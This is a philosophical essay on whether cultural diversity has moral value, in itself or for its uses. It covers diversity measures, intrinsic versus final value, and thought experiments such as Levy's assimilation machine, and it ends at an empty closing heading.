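# Is cultural diversity morally good? Its value in itself, its uses, and the argument from innovation

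## What does it mean to say that cultural variety is good?

Cultural diversity is the presence of several cultures, within one society or across the world. Philosophers have argued about its value at least since the nineteenth century, when John Stuart Mill credited Europe's progress to its variety of character and culture. Some hold that a world with many cultures is better simply for containing them. Others value the variety only for what it brings about, such as new ideas, wider choices or a clearer view of one's own way of life. Still others doubt that variety as such has any value.

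The best-known official statement is the Universal Declaration on Cultural Diversity, which UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted in 2001. Article 1 defends cultural diversity as a "source of exchange, innovation and creativity" and, as Heyd (2010) notes in *Cultural diversity and biodiversity*, supports this defence with an analogy to biological diversity. Article 4 says that no one may invoke cultural diversity to infringe human rights guaranteed by international law or to limit their scope. Koïchiro Matsuura, then UNESCO's Director-General, went beyond the claim that diversity is useful. He called its protection "an ethical imperative, inseparable from respect for human dignity", as UN News reported in *In a first, UNESCO adopts universal declaration on cultural diversity*.

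People may give up a source of innovation when they find a better one, as they would a tool, but an ethical imperative is different. Sholomon-Kornblit (2024), in *The Value of Cultural Diversity*, traces the Declaration's mixing of the two to its politics. In the trade negotiations of the early 1990s, France tried and failed to exempt films and other cultural goods from free trade. It then took its campaign to UNESCO, which the United States did not belong to at the time. There the campaign merged with older ideas, including the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's defence of the plurality of cultures against racism and the claim of newly independent states to a cultural wealth of their own. Sholomon-Kornblit concludes that the Declaration presents economic and political worth as ethical worth, and so shields it from criticism. A mixed origin doesn't make a claim false, but the complaint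 about the wording seems right, because "cultural diversity is valuable" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may not support another.

### Cultures, identities and viewpoints

A culture is, roughly, a shared and inherited system of meaning and practice: a language, a way of bringing up children, a calendar of festivals, a stock of stories. Philosophers disagree about how unified such a system must be, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Culture* sets out four accounts. Will Kymlicka's "societal culture" covers nearly the whole of life, from school and work to religion and leisure, and provides the setting in which its members make their choices. On his view, Catalans and Tibetans have a societal culture, but immigrant groups that keep some customs while joining a larger society do not. Critics object that accounts of this kind are essentialist, meaning that they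 assume all members share some defining set of values, which the members of real cultures never do. Alan Patten therefore defines a culture by what shaped its members, so people formed by the same schools, languages, media and family structures share a culture even if they believe different things. Seyla Benhabib and James Tully treat a culture as a continuing argument among its members about what their traditions mean. The remaining account defines a culture by which group people take themselves to belong to, rather than by anything else they share.

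The number of cultures in a place depends on which account of culture we use. A city with a hundred immigrant communities may have one societal culture in Kymlicka's sense, but a hundred cultures if we count identities.

Groups can also differ much more in identity than in outlook. In Northern Ireland, the standard example, the conflict divided Catholics from Protestants, yet surveys found considerable overlap in the two communities' values. Conversely, on Patten's account, people shaped by the same institutions may disagree about almost everything. Researchers who study problem-solving are mostly interested in viewpoint diversity, meaning differences in how people frame problems, search for solutions and predict outcomes. Even if these differences help a group invent things, it doesn't follow that a group gains anything when its members differ only in the community they identify with.

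"Cultural diversity" can also mean either variety within a society or variety across the world, which Heyd distinguishes, and one can change without the other. Suppose three countries of equal size each have one language, a different one in each. If their populations mix until every country has all three languages in equal parts, diversity within each country rises from one language to three. Diversity across the three countries taken together stays the same, and the differences between countries disappear. Since 1960, ecologists have called these quantities alpha diversity (within an area), gamma diversity (across the whole region) and beta diversity (between areas), as Sarkar (2010) recounts in *Diversity*. Someone who welcomes migration because it makes societies more diverse may therefore agree about the facts with someone who fears globalisation because it makes the world less diverse.

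### How to measure diversity, and who decides what counts

Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, finds that ecologists, economists and policy analysts use "diversity" to cover the same three components. Variety is the number of kinds. Balance is how evenly the members are spread among the kinds. Disparity is how different the kinds are from one another. Other things being equal, increasing any of them increases diversity. Disparity is the easiest to forget. Stirling gives the example of a community of twenty beetle species, which is less diverse than one with fewer species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals.

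Languages make the arithmetic easy to follow. In one society 91% of the people speak the main language and 1% speak each of nine others. In another, three languages have a third of the population each. The first society has more variety and the second has much better balance. A common way to put both on one scale is to square each language's share, add up the squares, and divide one by the total:

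$$D = \frac{1}{p_1^2 + p_2^2 + \dots + p_n^2}$$

For the ten-language society the squares add up to 0.829, so *D* is about 1.2. For the three-language society they add up to one third, so *D* is 3. The sum of squares is the chance that two people picked at random share a language (83% in the first society, 33% in the second). Its inverse is an "effective number", the number of equally common languages that would produce the same chance. So although the first society has ten languages, people there would mostly encounter one of them in daily life. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity*, gives the more extreme example of the great apes. There are eight species, but humans make up 99.99% of the individuals, so the effective number is barely above one. *Measuring Linguistic Diversity During COVID-19* (2021) used the sum of squares to compare countries by the languages people write in on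 Twitter, and found that the United States was mostly monolingual and Israel was mixed.

Squaring is a choice, though, and it makes small groups almost disappear. Leinster treats the formula as one member of a family,

$$D_q = \left(\sum_i p_i^q\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

in which the number *q* sets how little the rare kinds count. (At *q* = 1 the formula needs a limit.) At *q* = 0 every language counts once, however few people speak it, and the ten-language society is ahead by 10 to 3. At *q* = 1 its effective number has fallen to about 1.65, at *q* = 2 it is the 1.2 of the calculation above, and at the far end, where only the largest group matters, it is 1.1. The three-language society scores 3 throughout. The ranking flips when *q* is a little over one half. Leinster's view is that no value of *q* is the correct one, because people with different purposes have reason to choose differently. That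 seems right for cultures as well. Anyone who thinks every language precious should stay near zero. Anyone who cares how often people meet somebody unlike themselves has good reason to use the squares.

Disparity can reverse the ranking again. Stirling's formula multiplies together the shares of each pair of kinds and the distance between them, then adds up the results. If all the languages are equally far apart, at a distance of 1, the three-language society scores 0.33 and the ten-language society 0.086. But suppose the three languages are close relatives, like Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, and are only 0.2 apart, while the ten are unrelated and remain 1 apart. Then the three-language society's score drops to 0.067, and the ten-language society is more diverse.

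The figure of 0.2 does not come from counting speakers, and Heyd's objection applies here. He argues that no count of diversity is neutral, because somebody must first decide which differences matter. There is no fact about which of two rooms contains more objects until someone decides what counts as one object. If one supermarket stocks more kinds of soup and another stocks more brands of fewer kinds, no absolute standard settles which offers more variety. Cultures are even harder to count than soups, because they overlap and borrow from each other, and their members keep redrawing the boundaries. Heyd considers it circular to defend a social arrangement on the ground that it is diverse, because anyone who describes it as diverse must already have judged that its particular differences are worth having.

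The first half of the objection looks sound, and people who work on measurement accept much of it. Stirling holds that judgements of disparity come before any counting, and doubts that a single index could combine the three components in a uniquely robust way. He offers his formula as a way to try out different assumptions. Sarkar lists six conditions that ecologists have proposed for a good measure of diversity and reports that no measure can meet them all.

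The charge of circularity is less convincing, because deciding that a difference matters for some purpose is not the same as deciding that it is good. A linguist may count languages to draw a map, and an epidemiologist may count them to plan the translation of leaflets, but neither needs a view on whether the world should have more languages. Heyd also goes too far in concluding that it is impossible to judge whether one system is more diverse than another. Once people have agreed on the categories, some comparisons hold for every choice of *q*. Three equally common languages are more diverse than one, whatever weight rare languages get. The objection does rule out appealing to "more diversity" without saying what kind of difference is meant or why anyone should care about it.

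### Good in itself, good as an end, good for something

Even once the differences are settled, calling the resulting variety good is ambiguous, because things can be good in different ways. Something has instrumental value if it brings about something else that is good. It has final value if it is worth having as an end, and intrinsic value if it is valuable because of what it is in itself, whatever its effects or relations to other things.

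Moral philosophers long treated final and intrinsic value as the same, because they assumed that valuing a thing for its own sake means valuing it for its own properties. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, examine the case for distinguishing the two, and Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, retell the 1999 paper's example of Napoleon's hat. About 25 of the emperor's black felt hats survive, and one sold for $1.4 million at auction. The hat's value is not intrinsic, because it depends on a relation to Napoleon, who wore it. But people can treasure the hat without wanting to use it for anything, and in that sense they value it as an end.

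Many arguments for cultural variety treat it like the hat. The Declaration calls cultural diversity the common heritage of humanity, and heritage matters because of who made it and handed it on. If that is the reasoning, it supports final value. It doesn't imply that a culture would mean anything in a universe without people, so showing that it wouldn't is no refutation. Writers on the subject use these terms differently. Heyd allows that diversity might have "intrinsic" value even if that value comes from human curiosity and aesthetic appreciation, as with the treasures of the Louvre. Under the definitions above, this could at most be final value.

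Baum and Owe argue that the intrinsic value of diversity belongs to the group. They are responding to the objection that diversity might seem the wrong sort of thing to have intrinsic value, because it consists of relations. A frog has its own weight but, leaving aside the microbes in its gut, no diversity. A frog and a human together form a collection, and that collection is diverse as straightforwardly as the frog is heavy or light. Likewise, if the variety of cultures in a society has intrinsic value, that value belongs to the whole set, and no individual culture has a share of it. A culture that adds to the variety might be poor in every other respect.

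### Three ways of adding to moral goodness

The claim that variety adds to the moral goodness of a world or a society has at least three readings.

On one reading, the world is better for containing cultural variety, as a landscape might be better for containing both hills and water. Philosophers dispute whether this can be true when no one benefits. On the person-affecting view, a state of affairs can be better or worse only if it is so for someone. In a similar spirit, Heyd reports Brian Barry's challenge that when people say a more diverse world is richer, one should ask for whom.

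Another reading is that cultural variety is good as a means to better conduct or better lives. It might make people more tolerant or less cruel, or give them better options to choose from. This claim can be tested with ordinary evidence, and the answer could differ between countries.

The claim may also be that variety helps people understand what is right, because those who live among other ways of life may come to see what is wrong with their own. Bhikhu Parekh's defence of multicultural societies, which Heyd finds more compelling than the appeal to individual choice, is partly of this kind. Parekh argues that no culture expresses the whole range of human values, and that seeing their own culture from outside makes people less dogmatic about it.

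Variety can be good in one of these three senses without being good in the others. A traveller who watches a cruel custom may learn a great deal about why cruelty is wrong, although the world would be better without the custom and nobody's life goes better for it. A person may also learn what is right and go on behaving as before. Innovation, the benefit put forward in Article 1, does not by itself fit any of the three senses, because new techniques can make lives better or worse. An argument from "variety produces inventions" to "variety is morally good" needs a further premise about what the inventions do.

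None of the readings follows from the fact that people disagree about morality, since some of them may be right and others mistaken. Value pluralism is the theory that there are several basic values, such as liberty and equality, which can conflict and do not reduce to one. A pluralist can still hold that slavery is wrong everywhere. Relativism is the view that moral claims are true or justified only relative to a culture or a standpoint. It fits badly with the Declaration, although people often think it supports cultural diversity. If relativism were true, "cultural diversity is good" would hold only for cultures whose standards endorse it, and a society that prized uniformity would not be mistaken. Article 4 would also hold only for cultures whose standards endorse it, although the rights it rests on are supposed to bind every culture, including those that reject them. Sarkar illustrates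 the practical difficulty by asking whether the protection of cultural diversity extends to slavery, if slavery is the only thing that distinguishes an endangered culture from the rest.

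## Is variety good in itself?

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas thought an angel better than a stone, but he denied that two angels must therefore be better than one angel and one stone. Hurka (1983) quotes the remark in *Value and population size*, and Baum and Owe draw from it the intuition that two kinds of thing are better than one, other things being equal. Heyd recounts that the philosopher Leibniz used a similar idea to explain evil, arguing that a world without distinctions would have contained no evil but would not have been the best possible world.

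Hurka is writing about how many people there should be. Many people think that adding someone to a small population does more good than adding someone to a large one, and he looks for principles that fit this. If the same holds for kinds of thing, the first member of a kind adds more value than the second, and the second more than the third. The angel and the stone are then worth more than the two angels only if the value falls fast enough. Suppose a lone angel is worth 10 and a stone is worth 1. If the second angel adds 5, two angels are worth 15 and the mixed pair only 11. The mixed pair is worth more only if the second angel adds less than 1. Aquinas's remark is compatible with either result, since he rejected only an inference.

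Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft theory of what makes one world better than another, puts declining value into a formula. In its toy model, an amount *x* of wellbeing within one kind of experience contributes

$$\frac{x}{x+1}$$

to the value of the world. (The model also lets similar kinds overlap, which makes no difference to the point here.) The first unit of wellbeing adds 0.5, the second about 0.17 and the third about 0.08. Eighteen units of a single kind are worth 0.95, but two units of each of nine kinds are worth 6. The formula has no separate term for diversity. Variety comes out ahead because repeats add so little.

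Forethought's examples include Michelangelo's *David*, which seems to matter more than any replica, and the first journey to the South Pole, which seems a greater achievement than the thousandth. These examples aren't decisive, because the original statue may owe its special value to its history, as Napoleon's hat does. Another argument is that most people, if offered an enormously long life, would choose many kinds of wonderful experience over endless repeats of the best one, even if they were guaranteed never to be bored. Perhaps, then, variety between lives matters too. But a person who relives one day for a thousand years misses out on other days, while a thousand people who each live the same excellent life once don't miss out in that way. Forethought answers that an impartial judge should imagine living through all the lives in turn, a respectable but disputed idea in ethics.

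### Judging things in isolation

In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore tests for intrinsic value by asking which things we would still judge good if they existed by themselves. The test is meant to catch the common mistake of treating whatever we can't do without as good in itself. For example, we can't do without medicine in an epidemic, but a universe that held only medicine would be worth nothing.

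Moore combined the test with what he called the principle of organic unities, according to which the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. His example in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics* is a person's awareness of a beautiful object. The object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it, and awareness alone can't be worth much, since people are often aware of dull things. Yet the two together are very good. Moore thought a valuable whole might consist entirely of parts with no value of their own, and he warned against attributing the whole's value to those parts.

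This matters for cultures because it separates being part of something good from being a means to it. If the world worked differently, we could in principle have a good result without the means that now produces it, but a particular whole can't exist without its parts. So someone who thinks that ten cultures together form something valuable needn't regard any of them as a tool. Defending variety this way seems to require Moore's principle or something near it, since otherwise ten cultures can be worth no more than the sum of what each is worth alone. Many philosophers accept the principle, though *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on it.

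Diversity always belongs to a collection, so the test needs a small adjustment. The natural one is to compare two isolated collections that differ only in variety, but this comparison is hard to arrange.

Schwitzgebel (2026), in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, asks readers to imagine a planet on the far side of the galaxy that nobody on Earth will ever see or affect, and to consider what they should hope it is like for its own sake. He expects them to prefer life to bare rock, and reefs and rainforests to microbes alone. He also expects them to want creatures that can make art and tell jokes, and that differ in their passions and ideas. He argues that this value is distinct from beauty, because beauty requires at least an imaginary spectator and the planet would be good without one. He acknowledges that he has not argued for the view and has "only stated it vividly".

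Most of his comparisons change something besides variety. Foxes can enjoy themselves and microbes presumably can't, so someone who cared only about happiness would also choose the planet with foxes. Only the comparison between like-minded and differently minded creatures comes close to isolating variety, and even there it is hard not to picture the like-minded planet as a dull place to live.

Baum and Owe control the comparison better. They imagine that the universe is about to be destroyed and humanity can save three objects in a capsule that will float in the void forever. They would save a cup, a ball and a shoe rather than three cups, although nobody will ever see them. But these would be the last relics of human civilisation, so their value might lie in that connection. Baum and Owe therefore replace them with a "blargh", a "criftula" and a "dombit", about which we know nothing except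 that they differ, and let a random process choose what is saved. They would still hope for one of each. They would also hope for three people of different backgrounds rather than three of the same background, provided that the mixture made no difference to how well anyone's life went.

The blarghs are about as clean a case as anyone could construct, which makes it hard to feel much about them. Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, would feel nothing. Moore imagined two worlds without inhabitants, one beautiful and one filthy, and thought the beautiful one better. Livermore sees no moral difference between them, because he thinks a world matters only through the experiences of those who live in it. The variety he values is variety in those experiences.

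In Livermore's own thought experiment, a civilisation plans to settle distant stars by sending ships full of frozen embryos. It can build many ships if all of them carry copies of the same million embryos, or fewer ships if every ship carries a different million. Livermore removes the practical reasons for preferring different populations by stipulating that the extra ships more than make up for the risk of one disaster destroying every copy, and that the colonists don't mind having duplicates elsewhere. He also stipulates that total wellbeing is higher with the copies. If the smaller number of varied colonies still seems better in some respect, the reason must be the variety. It probably will seem better to many people. The case doesn't require anyone to care about blarghs, and it is closer to the question about cultures, since a culture shapes how its members experience the world. But readers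 have to accept the stipulation about wellbeing, and they may not manage to keep it in mind.

### How much wellbeing is variety worth?

If these cases do show that variety has some value in itself, its practical importance depends on how much. Baum and Owe explore this with a "cosmic genie", adapted from debates about what a very powerful AI might do. The genie will rearrange the entire universe, once, into whatever pattern is morally best. If wellbeing is what matters, the best pattern may be one supremely happy arrangement of atoms repeated everywhere. Should we ask for more variety, even if that meant less happiness?

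Both authors think that diversity should count for little when other values are at stake. One would use it only to choose between arrangements that are otherwise equal, while the other would give up a little wellbeing for it.

A hypothetical world U has one culture and 100 units of wellbeing, while a world W has ten cultures and 99 units. If variety only breaks ties between worlds with equal wellbeing, U is better, and it would still be better if W had 99.999 units. If each culture after the first is instead worth 0.2 units, W's nine further cultures add 1.8, for a total of 100.8, and W is better. W is better than U whenever each further culture is worth more than one ninth of a unit, or about 0.11.

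A fixed bonus for each additional culture can outweigh any amount of wellbeing if there are enough cultures. A world X with 600 cultures and no wellbeing would score 119.8 and beat both earlier worlds. Someone who wants variety to have some weight, but not that much, can let the bonus level off. If *n* is the number of cultures, a bonus of 2 × (1 − 1/*n*) is also 1.8 for ten cultures, but it never reaches 2.

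| How variety counts | U: 1 culture, wellbeing 100 | W: 10 cultures, wellbeing 99 | X: 600 cultures, wellbeing 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only to break ties | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| 0.2 for each further culture | 100 | 100.8 | 119.8 |
| A bonus that levels off below 2 | 100 | 100.8 | 2.0 |

The result also depends on how we count cultures. If one culture in W is as dominant as the main language in the earlier ten-language example, the effective number of cultures, calculated from the squared shares, is 1.2. At 0.2 for each further effective culture, the bonus shrinks to 0.04 and U again ranks higher.

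Any bonus of this kind can violate the Pareto principle, which holds that a world is better if some people are better off in it and nobody is worse off. Suppose that the same people would live in either world, and that each would be slightly better off in U. Anyone who prefers W then prefers a world that is worse for everyone in it. Livermore accepts the violation, pointing out that variety can only break ties unless it sometimes overrides the principle.

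Forethought shows that valuing variety in itself conflicts with two principles included in nearly every standard theory of population ethics. Its argument starts with a world of very different people whose lives are all excellent. Raising everyone to the level of the happiest person improves that world, by the Pareto principle. Replacing everyone with copies of that person then leaves the levels of wellbeing unchanged, so the result is exactly as good as the world before the replacement, by the principle that it doesn't matter who has which level. A world of identical copies is therefore better than the original, varied world. Anyone who finds this conclusion wrong has to give up or restrict at least one of the two principles. Forethought restricts both, so that they apply only when the variety stays the same.

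Using variety only as a tie-breaker, when everything else is equal, avoids preferring a world that is worse for everyone, but exact ties hardly ever occur. Bouville (2007) argues in *Is diversity good?* that if diversity counts only in such cases, we might as well ignore it. This slightly overstates the problem, because nobody can measure the wellbeing of whole societies precisely. People who adopt the tie-breaker will in practice treat near ties as ties, so variety will sometimes decide the matter.

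There are also ties that variety shouldn't decide. Livermore imagines a medicine that can save either a small group with a rare culture or an equal number of people from a large and uniform one. Even if variety counted only as a tie-breaker, it would favour the small group, but most people would surely want a lottery. Livermore suggests that equal respect for persons may rule out considering variety here, but not in decisions that mainly affect who will come to exist. Mosquera (2015), in *The Harm They Inflict When Values Conflict*, takes a similar view of ecosystems, where diversity is valuable but harm to individuals can override it.

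### Bank robbers and poor people

Baum and Owe describe Patrick Shin's argument that the value of racial diversity isn't intrinsic, because it depends on the setting. Racial diversity matters in some settings, such as education. But Shin claims it would be absurd to care whether a gang of violent bank robbers, or the hostages they have taken, are racially diverse. He also argues that racial diversity wouldn't matter in a group of donors to disaster relief.

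Baum and Owe reply by imagining the robbers in the capsule. They argue that if three robbers had to be the last people in existence, and their lives would go equally well whatever the mixture, a mixed group would be better. Shin might well disagree. A simpler reply is that a small value can be present without giving anyone a reason to think about it. With hostages in danger, nobody would be thinking about the gang's diversity, even if it were worth something.

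Bouville also raises a related question that is harder to answer, which is why skin colour would contribute to valuable diversity if hair colour doesn't. People usually mention a history of discrimination, but an intrinsic value can't depend on history. He also imagines a man and a woman who have led almost identical lives. She adds hardly anything to the diversity of a group that he belongs to, which suggests that sex only correlates with the differences people care about. These arguments are weaker against cultural diversity than against diversity of race or sex, because two languages, or two ways of bringing up children, are very different whatever their history. But they do apply to groups that live in the same way under different names, since these groups contribute almost no variety of culture, even if such variety is good in itself.

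Other cases involve differences we would rather not have. Bouville notes that in a population where most people are clever and healthy, more stupidity and sickness would increase diversity, and so would sending more women to prison to balance the number of men there. Sarkar's paper *Diversity* makes the same point about money. If 95 of 100 people are comfortable and 5 are poor, the effective number of wealth classes is 1.1. If another 45 become poor, it rises to 2, the maximum for two classes.

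Bouville concludes only that diversity can't be the sole or supreme good, and Sarkar only that we shouldn't endorse it in every context. Both are plainly right, but diversity could still have a modest value. Baum and Owe try to go further. They argue that people who value variety mean different kinds of thing, such as species or customs, not different amounts of one thing, such as wealth. They add that on some definitions unequal amounts make a collection less diverse, because they reduce its balance. This doesn't refute Sarkar's wealth example. He measures how evenly people are spread among wealth classes, while Baum and Owe measure how evenly wealth is spread among families, and nothing makes his measure illegitimate.

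The best reply for people who value variety in itself is to remove the harm from the example. If all four families are equally happy, a pair with one rich family and one poor one is no longer obviously worse than a pair of rich families. Poverty is bad mostly because of what it does to the poor, and someone who gives variety a small weight can say that this harm far outweighs any gain in variety.

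### A variety of pains

Pain is a harder case because it is bad even apart from its consequences. Baum and Owe imagine that the capsule must carry three people in agony, and ask whether it would be better for them to suffer three different kinds of pain or all the same kind. They struggle with the question but lean towards the same kind. If they are right, variety doesn't always make a collection better.

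Livermore considers whether variety of suffering is good or bad, and both answers are hard to accept. If it were good, a strange and terrible life could be preferable to a happy and ordinary one simply because it was unusual. If it were bad, there would be some reason to concentrate suffering in a single kind, and identical miseries in many people might be less bad than different miseries in fewer people. Forethought's formula has the same problem, because by default the draft treats bad experiences like good ones. The first unit of an agony then counts for 0.5, and after many repeats a further unit counts for almost nothing. The draft describes some of its own results for very bad worlds as "hard to stomach".

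Livermore's solution is to count variety only among good experiences and to treat suffering as equally bad whether it is common or rare. This looks lopsided, but he sees no reason to treat good and bad the same way, and it gives the most believable answers. A cultural practice therefore gains no value from being distinctive if what makes it distinctive is the harm it does to people. Sarkar mentions the Indian caste system, which presumably adds to the variety of social structures within Hindu society. On Livermore's view, the suffering it causes adds nothing to the variety worth having.

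### Can there be too much?

Katie McShane, whom Baum and Owe quote, imagines a world with so many different kinds of things that "there is hardly any unity, cohesion, or integrity possible". She is writing about nature, but many people have the same worry about societies. Baum and Owe reply that an ecosystem with too many species would stop working, and that this is an instrumental harm. To set that harm aside, they imagine a box that makes whatever goes into it as diverse as possible and has no other effect. The question is then whether we should put things into the box.

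They are drawn to a happy medium, but on balance they favour using the box. Excess is harmful in real life, so people can't easily imagine it as harmless. The human mind also copes badly with very complex things. The preference for a happy medium may also be aesthetic, like preferring a painting that is neither bare nor cluttered.

This last reason is hard to reconcile with their treatment of Shin, where they appealed to the idea that diversity is beautiful and glorious and asked why that shouldn't be true of robbers. If beauty counts as evidence when it supports variety, it should also count when it supports a limit.

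Baum and Owe's own example shows a limit on variety among cultures. The box might give everyone a common language, so that society could carry on, and a second language that nobody else speaks. There would be an enormous number of languages, but a language with one speaker is hardly a language, and the same goes for customs and festivals. A culture is something people share, so if everyone had a separate one, there would be no cultures left. Dividing people into more cultures therefore can't always be better, even if more variety in general is. Baum and Owe would also stop short of the maximum number of kinds, but for a different reason. Out of 100 objects, they would choose only 80 to 90 kinds, so that some kinds had more members than others and the whole formed a more interesting pattern.

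### Is it only taste?

According to Baum and Owe, George Sher dismisses the intrinsic value of social diversity as personal opinion based on aesthetic taste. Bouville also calls it "mere opinion", because no experiment or observation could prove it. Baum and Owe answer that no claim about intrinsic value can be proved that way. Nobody has proved that happiness is good in itself either, and rejecting all reliance on moral intuitions would mean rejecting much of moral philosophy.

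The answer is fair, but the two claims are not equally well supported. Almost everyone agrees that agony is bad, however we describe the case. The preference for variety is weaker, changes with the example, and is easier to explain away. Forethought discusses two explanations. Variety usually helps people explore and learn, so they may have come to like it even where it does neither. And since nobody is sure which things are valuable, a varied world is a sensible hedge. Forethought still finds a world of copies worse after allowing for both, but others may find that little of their preference remains. Given these doubts, the small weight that Baum and Owe give to diversity seems about right.

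In an essay replying to Schwitzgebel, the philosopher Walter Veit rejects the whole method. He writes that it is "so easy for us to just take the things we value" and declare them intrinsically valuable. A reader commenting on Veit's essay takes him to be objecting to the inference from a strong and widely shared feeling that something is good to the claim that it is good independently of anyone who values it. This is a serious objection to the distant planet example. Schwitzgebel asks what we would hope for, and the answer is primarily a fact about us, even if the planet is out of sight and everybody gives the same answer.

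But the objection applies to happiness as much as to variety, so it gives no reason to think that variety in particular is worthless. If Veit is right, people can still value a world of many cultures for its own sake, but they can't tell someone who is indifferent to variety that he has overlooked a fact.

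## Is something lost when a culture disappears and nobody is worse off?

If variety has only a small value, that value may not explain why people mind so much when a culture dies out. The philosopher Neil Levy argued along these lines in 2002 with a thought experiment that Baum and Owe recount. An "assimilation machine" turns members of a disadvantaged minority into members of the majority. For example, Inuit or Aboriginal Australians come out as Western, English-speaking liberals. They enter willingly, feel no pain, and may well be better off, because they acquire the advantages of belonging to the dominant culture. Once everyone in the minority has been through the machine, their old culture no longer exists. Many people feel that this is bad, even if its former members are better off.

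These examples make the feeling hard to interpret, because both peoples were mistreated by the societies they would join. Heyd thinks policies to support cultures usually come from guilt about past injustice rather than an ideal of diversity, and he sees a similar guilt in the special efforts people make to save eagles and pandas. One might also object that the minority's disadvantage should end without anyone having to change. A cleaner case would be a small, prosperous culture that nobody has ever mistreated, whose members come to prefer their neighbours' way of life and use the machine to adopt it. The sense of loss is probably weaker here, but it doesn't seem to disappear.

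### One culture fewer

Levy rejects the obvious explanation for our regret, that the world has become less varied, by adapting an argument Elliott Sober made about species in 1986. If variety were all that mattered, losing a few species out of a great many would be a small loss. Some environmentalists worry a great deal about any extinction, so they must value something else as well. Similarly, where many cultures remain, losing one reduces variety only slightly, and our regret seems out of proportion to that reduction.

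The earlier calculations support this. In the society with one dominant language and nine tiny ones, the effective number of languages falls only from 1.21 to 1.18 if the speakers of one small language switch to the main one. With the bonus that levels off, going from ten cultures to nine lowers wellbeing by 0.02 units, compared with 1 unit for going from two to one.

One reply is that small losses add up. *The Value of Biodiversity*, a set of course notes on Sober's paper, describes the worry that people who think each species matters little will ignore each extinction until they have allowed a great many. The same worry may be a good reason to adopt a general policy of protecting cultures. But it depends on the effect of many losses, so it doesn't explain why people regret the loss of a single culture even when no others are at risk.

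A better reply is that some cultures contribute much more to variety than others. A language with no living relatives is further from the rest than Danish is from Norwegian, so on a measure that includes disparity, its loss might not be slight. The thought experiment can avoid this objection if, whenever a culture goes through the machine, a new one forms elsewhere that is just as large and just as different from all the others, so that variety never falls. Someone who mourned the Inuit way of life would still hardly be consoled by the replacement. This version supports Levy's conclusion without assuming that the loss of variety is small.

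A place can also become less culturally diverse without any culture dying out. Morrow (2023), in *Towards a Consensus on the Intrinsic Value of Biodiversity*, warns against confusing the value of life's variety with the value of particular species, and points out that a species can vanish from one place while surviving elsewhere. That place becomes less diverse although nothing has gone extinct. Similarly, a city becomes less varied if its only Armenian neighbourhood disperses, but Armenian culture continues. The value of a particular culture therefore differs from the value of having many, and we can lose either without the other.

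Baum and Owe find Levy's argument plausible but point out that it shows only that diversity can't be the sole reason to value a culture. They are right, so their own case for diversity still stands. But most of the regret over a culture's disappearance must then come from something other than the loss of diversity.

### What one culture is worth

Albert Musschenga looks for that basis in the cultures themselves. Heyd reports Musschenga's view that cultures enrich human life whether or not they help anyone adapt to circumstances. A culture can keep its beauty, elegance, simplicity and uniqueness even while losing out to rivals. Musschenga wrote in the Netherlands in the 1990s, when many people had come to see support for minority cultures as an obstacle to integration. He concluded that the Dutch majority should still preserve minority cultures that were clearly different and had considerable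 intrinsic value.

This fits the sense of loss better than variety does, because a replacement culture might be beautiful but wouldn't be beautiful in the same ways. Uniqueness, though, doesn't belong on the list because, unlike a song's beauty, it depends on what else exists. A culture is unique only if no other culture resembles it, so valuing its uniqueness is partly a way of valuing variety.

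Musschenga's conclusion also requires someone to judge which cultures have considerable value. The majority is in a poor position to judge, since outsiders may miss what is elegant about a joke or a rule of courtesy. And a plain culture might not qualify, although people would still be sad if it disappeared.

### Do the reasons for saving species apply to cultures?

Environmentalists have long defended things whose disappearance might harm no one. Heyd examines whether several of their reasons also apply to cultures, and finds that most support preserving either species or cultures, but not both.

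One of them is awe at the immensely long time nature took to produce the living world, which may lead people to conclude that they should leave it alone. Heyd argues that this can't hold for languages and customs, because people made them, and we may destroy our own creations or let them die. But no living speaker of an old language created it, and Heyd says that cultures are not designed experiments and in this respect evolve more like species. Awe therefore seems as fitting for an old language as for an old forest. His stronger objection is that people are selective about what they want to save. By one estimate, 99.9% of all species that ever existed are extinct, and nobody regrets the loss of the dinosaurs or campaigns to save rats.

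The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin suggested that a newly adapted species is a kind of achievement, comparable to a work of art. Heyd replies that an achievement takes intentional effort, which is absent in nature, and that to respect an achievement is to respect whoever made the effort. So respect for achievement applies to cultures but not to species, and even among cultural products it fits epics and cathedrals better than grammar, which nobody set out to invent.

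Heritage works in much the same way. Our ancestors formed ways of life that they cared about and wanted to continue, and we may feel that we owe it to them to keep these going. Species, by contrast, have no preferences to satisfy or frustrate, as even *Duties to Endangered Species* grants. If the dead do have claims on us, Levy's machine may wrong them, in which case somebody is worse off after all. But such claims must be limited. Many people's ancestors also wanted their descendants to marry within the faith, and few would say that this settles whom anyone should marry.

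Of the arguments for preserving species, the one from beauty applies best to cultures. As Heyd describes Sober's view, species and works of art are both unique, gain value from being rare and belong in their original setting, and neither has value apart from human appreciation. Much of this is true of cultures too. But while admiring a rare orchid does it no harm, a culture survives only if people spend their lives practising it, and they may want to live differently.

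The wish to keep a record applies to both species and cultures, but a record doesn't make up for the loss. Heyd observes that zoos, gene banks and tribal reservations satisfy our curiosity while confirming that the form of life has declined. The operators of Levy's machine could film every ceremony and write down every story before switching it on. That would largely satisfy an archivist, but other people would still feel the loss.

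Livermore values variety of experience in both cases, so he doesn't need the analogy. The extinction of a species matters to him if its members experienced the world in their own way, for instance through unusual senses or a different social life. By the same reasoning, the extinction of the Neanderthals was a grave loss, and so is the disappearance of languages and religions. He cites an estimate that 90% of today's languages will be extinct or severely endangered within a century. He also sees a reason to oppose sparing prey animals by giving predators vegetarian food and toys to chase. This would reduce suffering, but it might make the lives of wild animals more alike.

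However, Livermore's view doesn't give things extra value because they already exist. He would welcome an artificial species with a new kind of experience, and he acknowledges that his view lacks the connection to history that conservationists usually care about. On his view, a new culture that offered equally distinctive experiences would fully make up for the loss of an old one. He can explain why we might regret having fewer ways of life, but not why we would regret losing a particular one.

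### Worse for whom?

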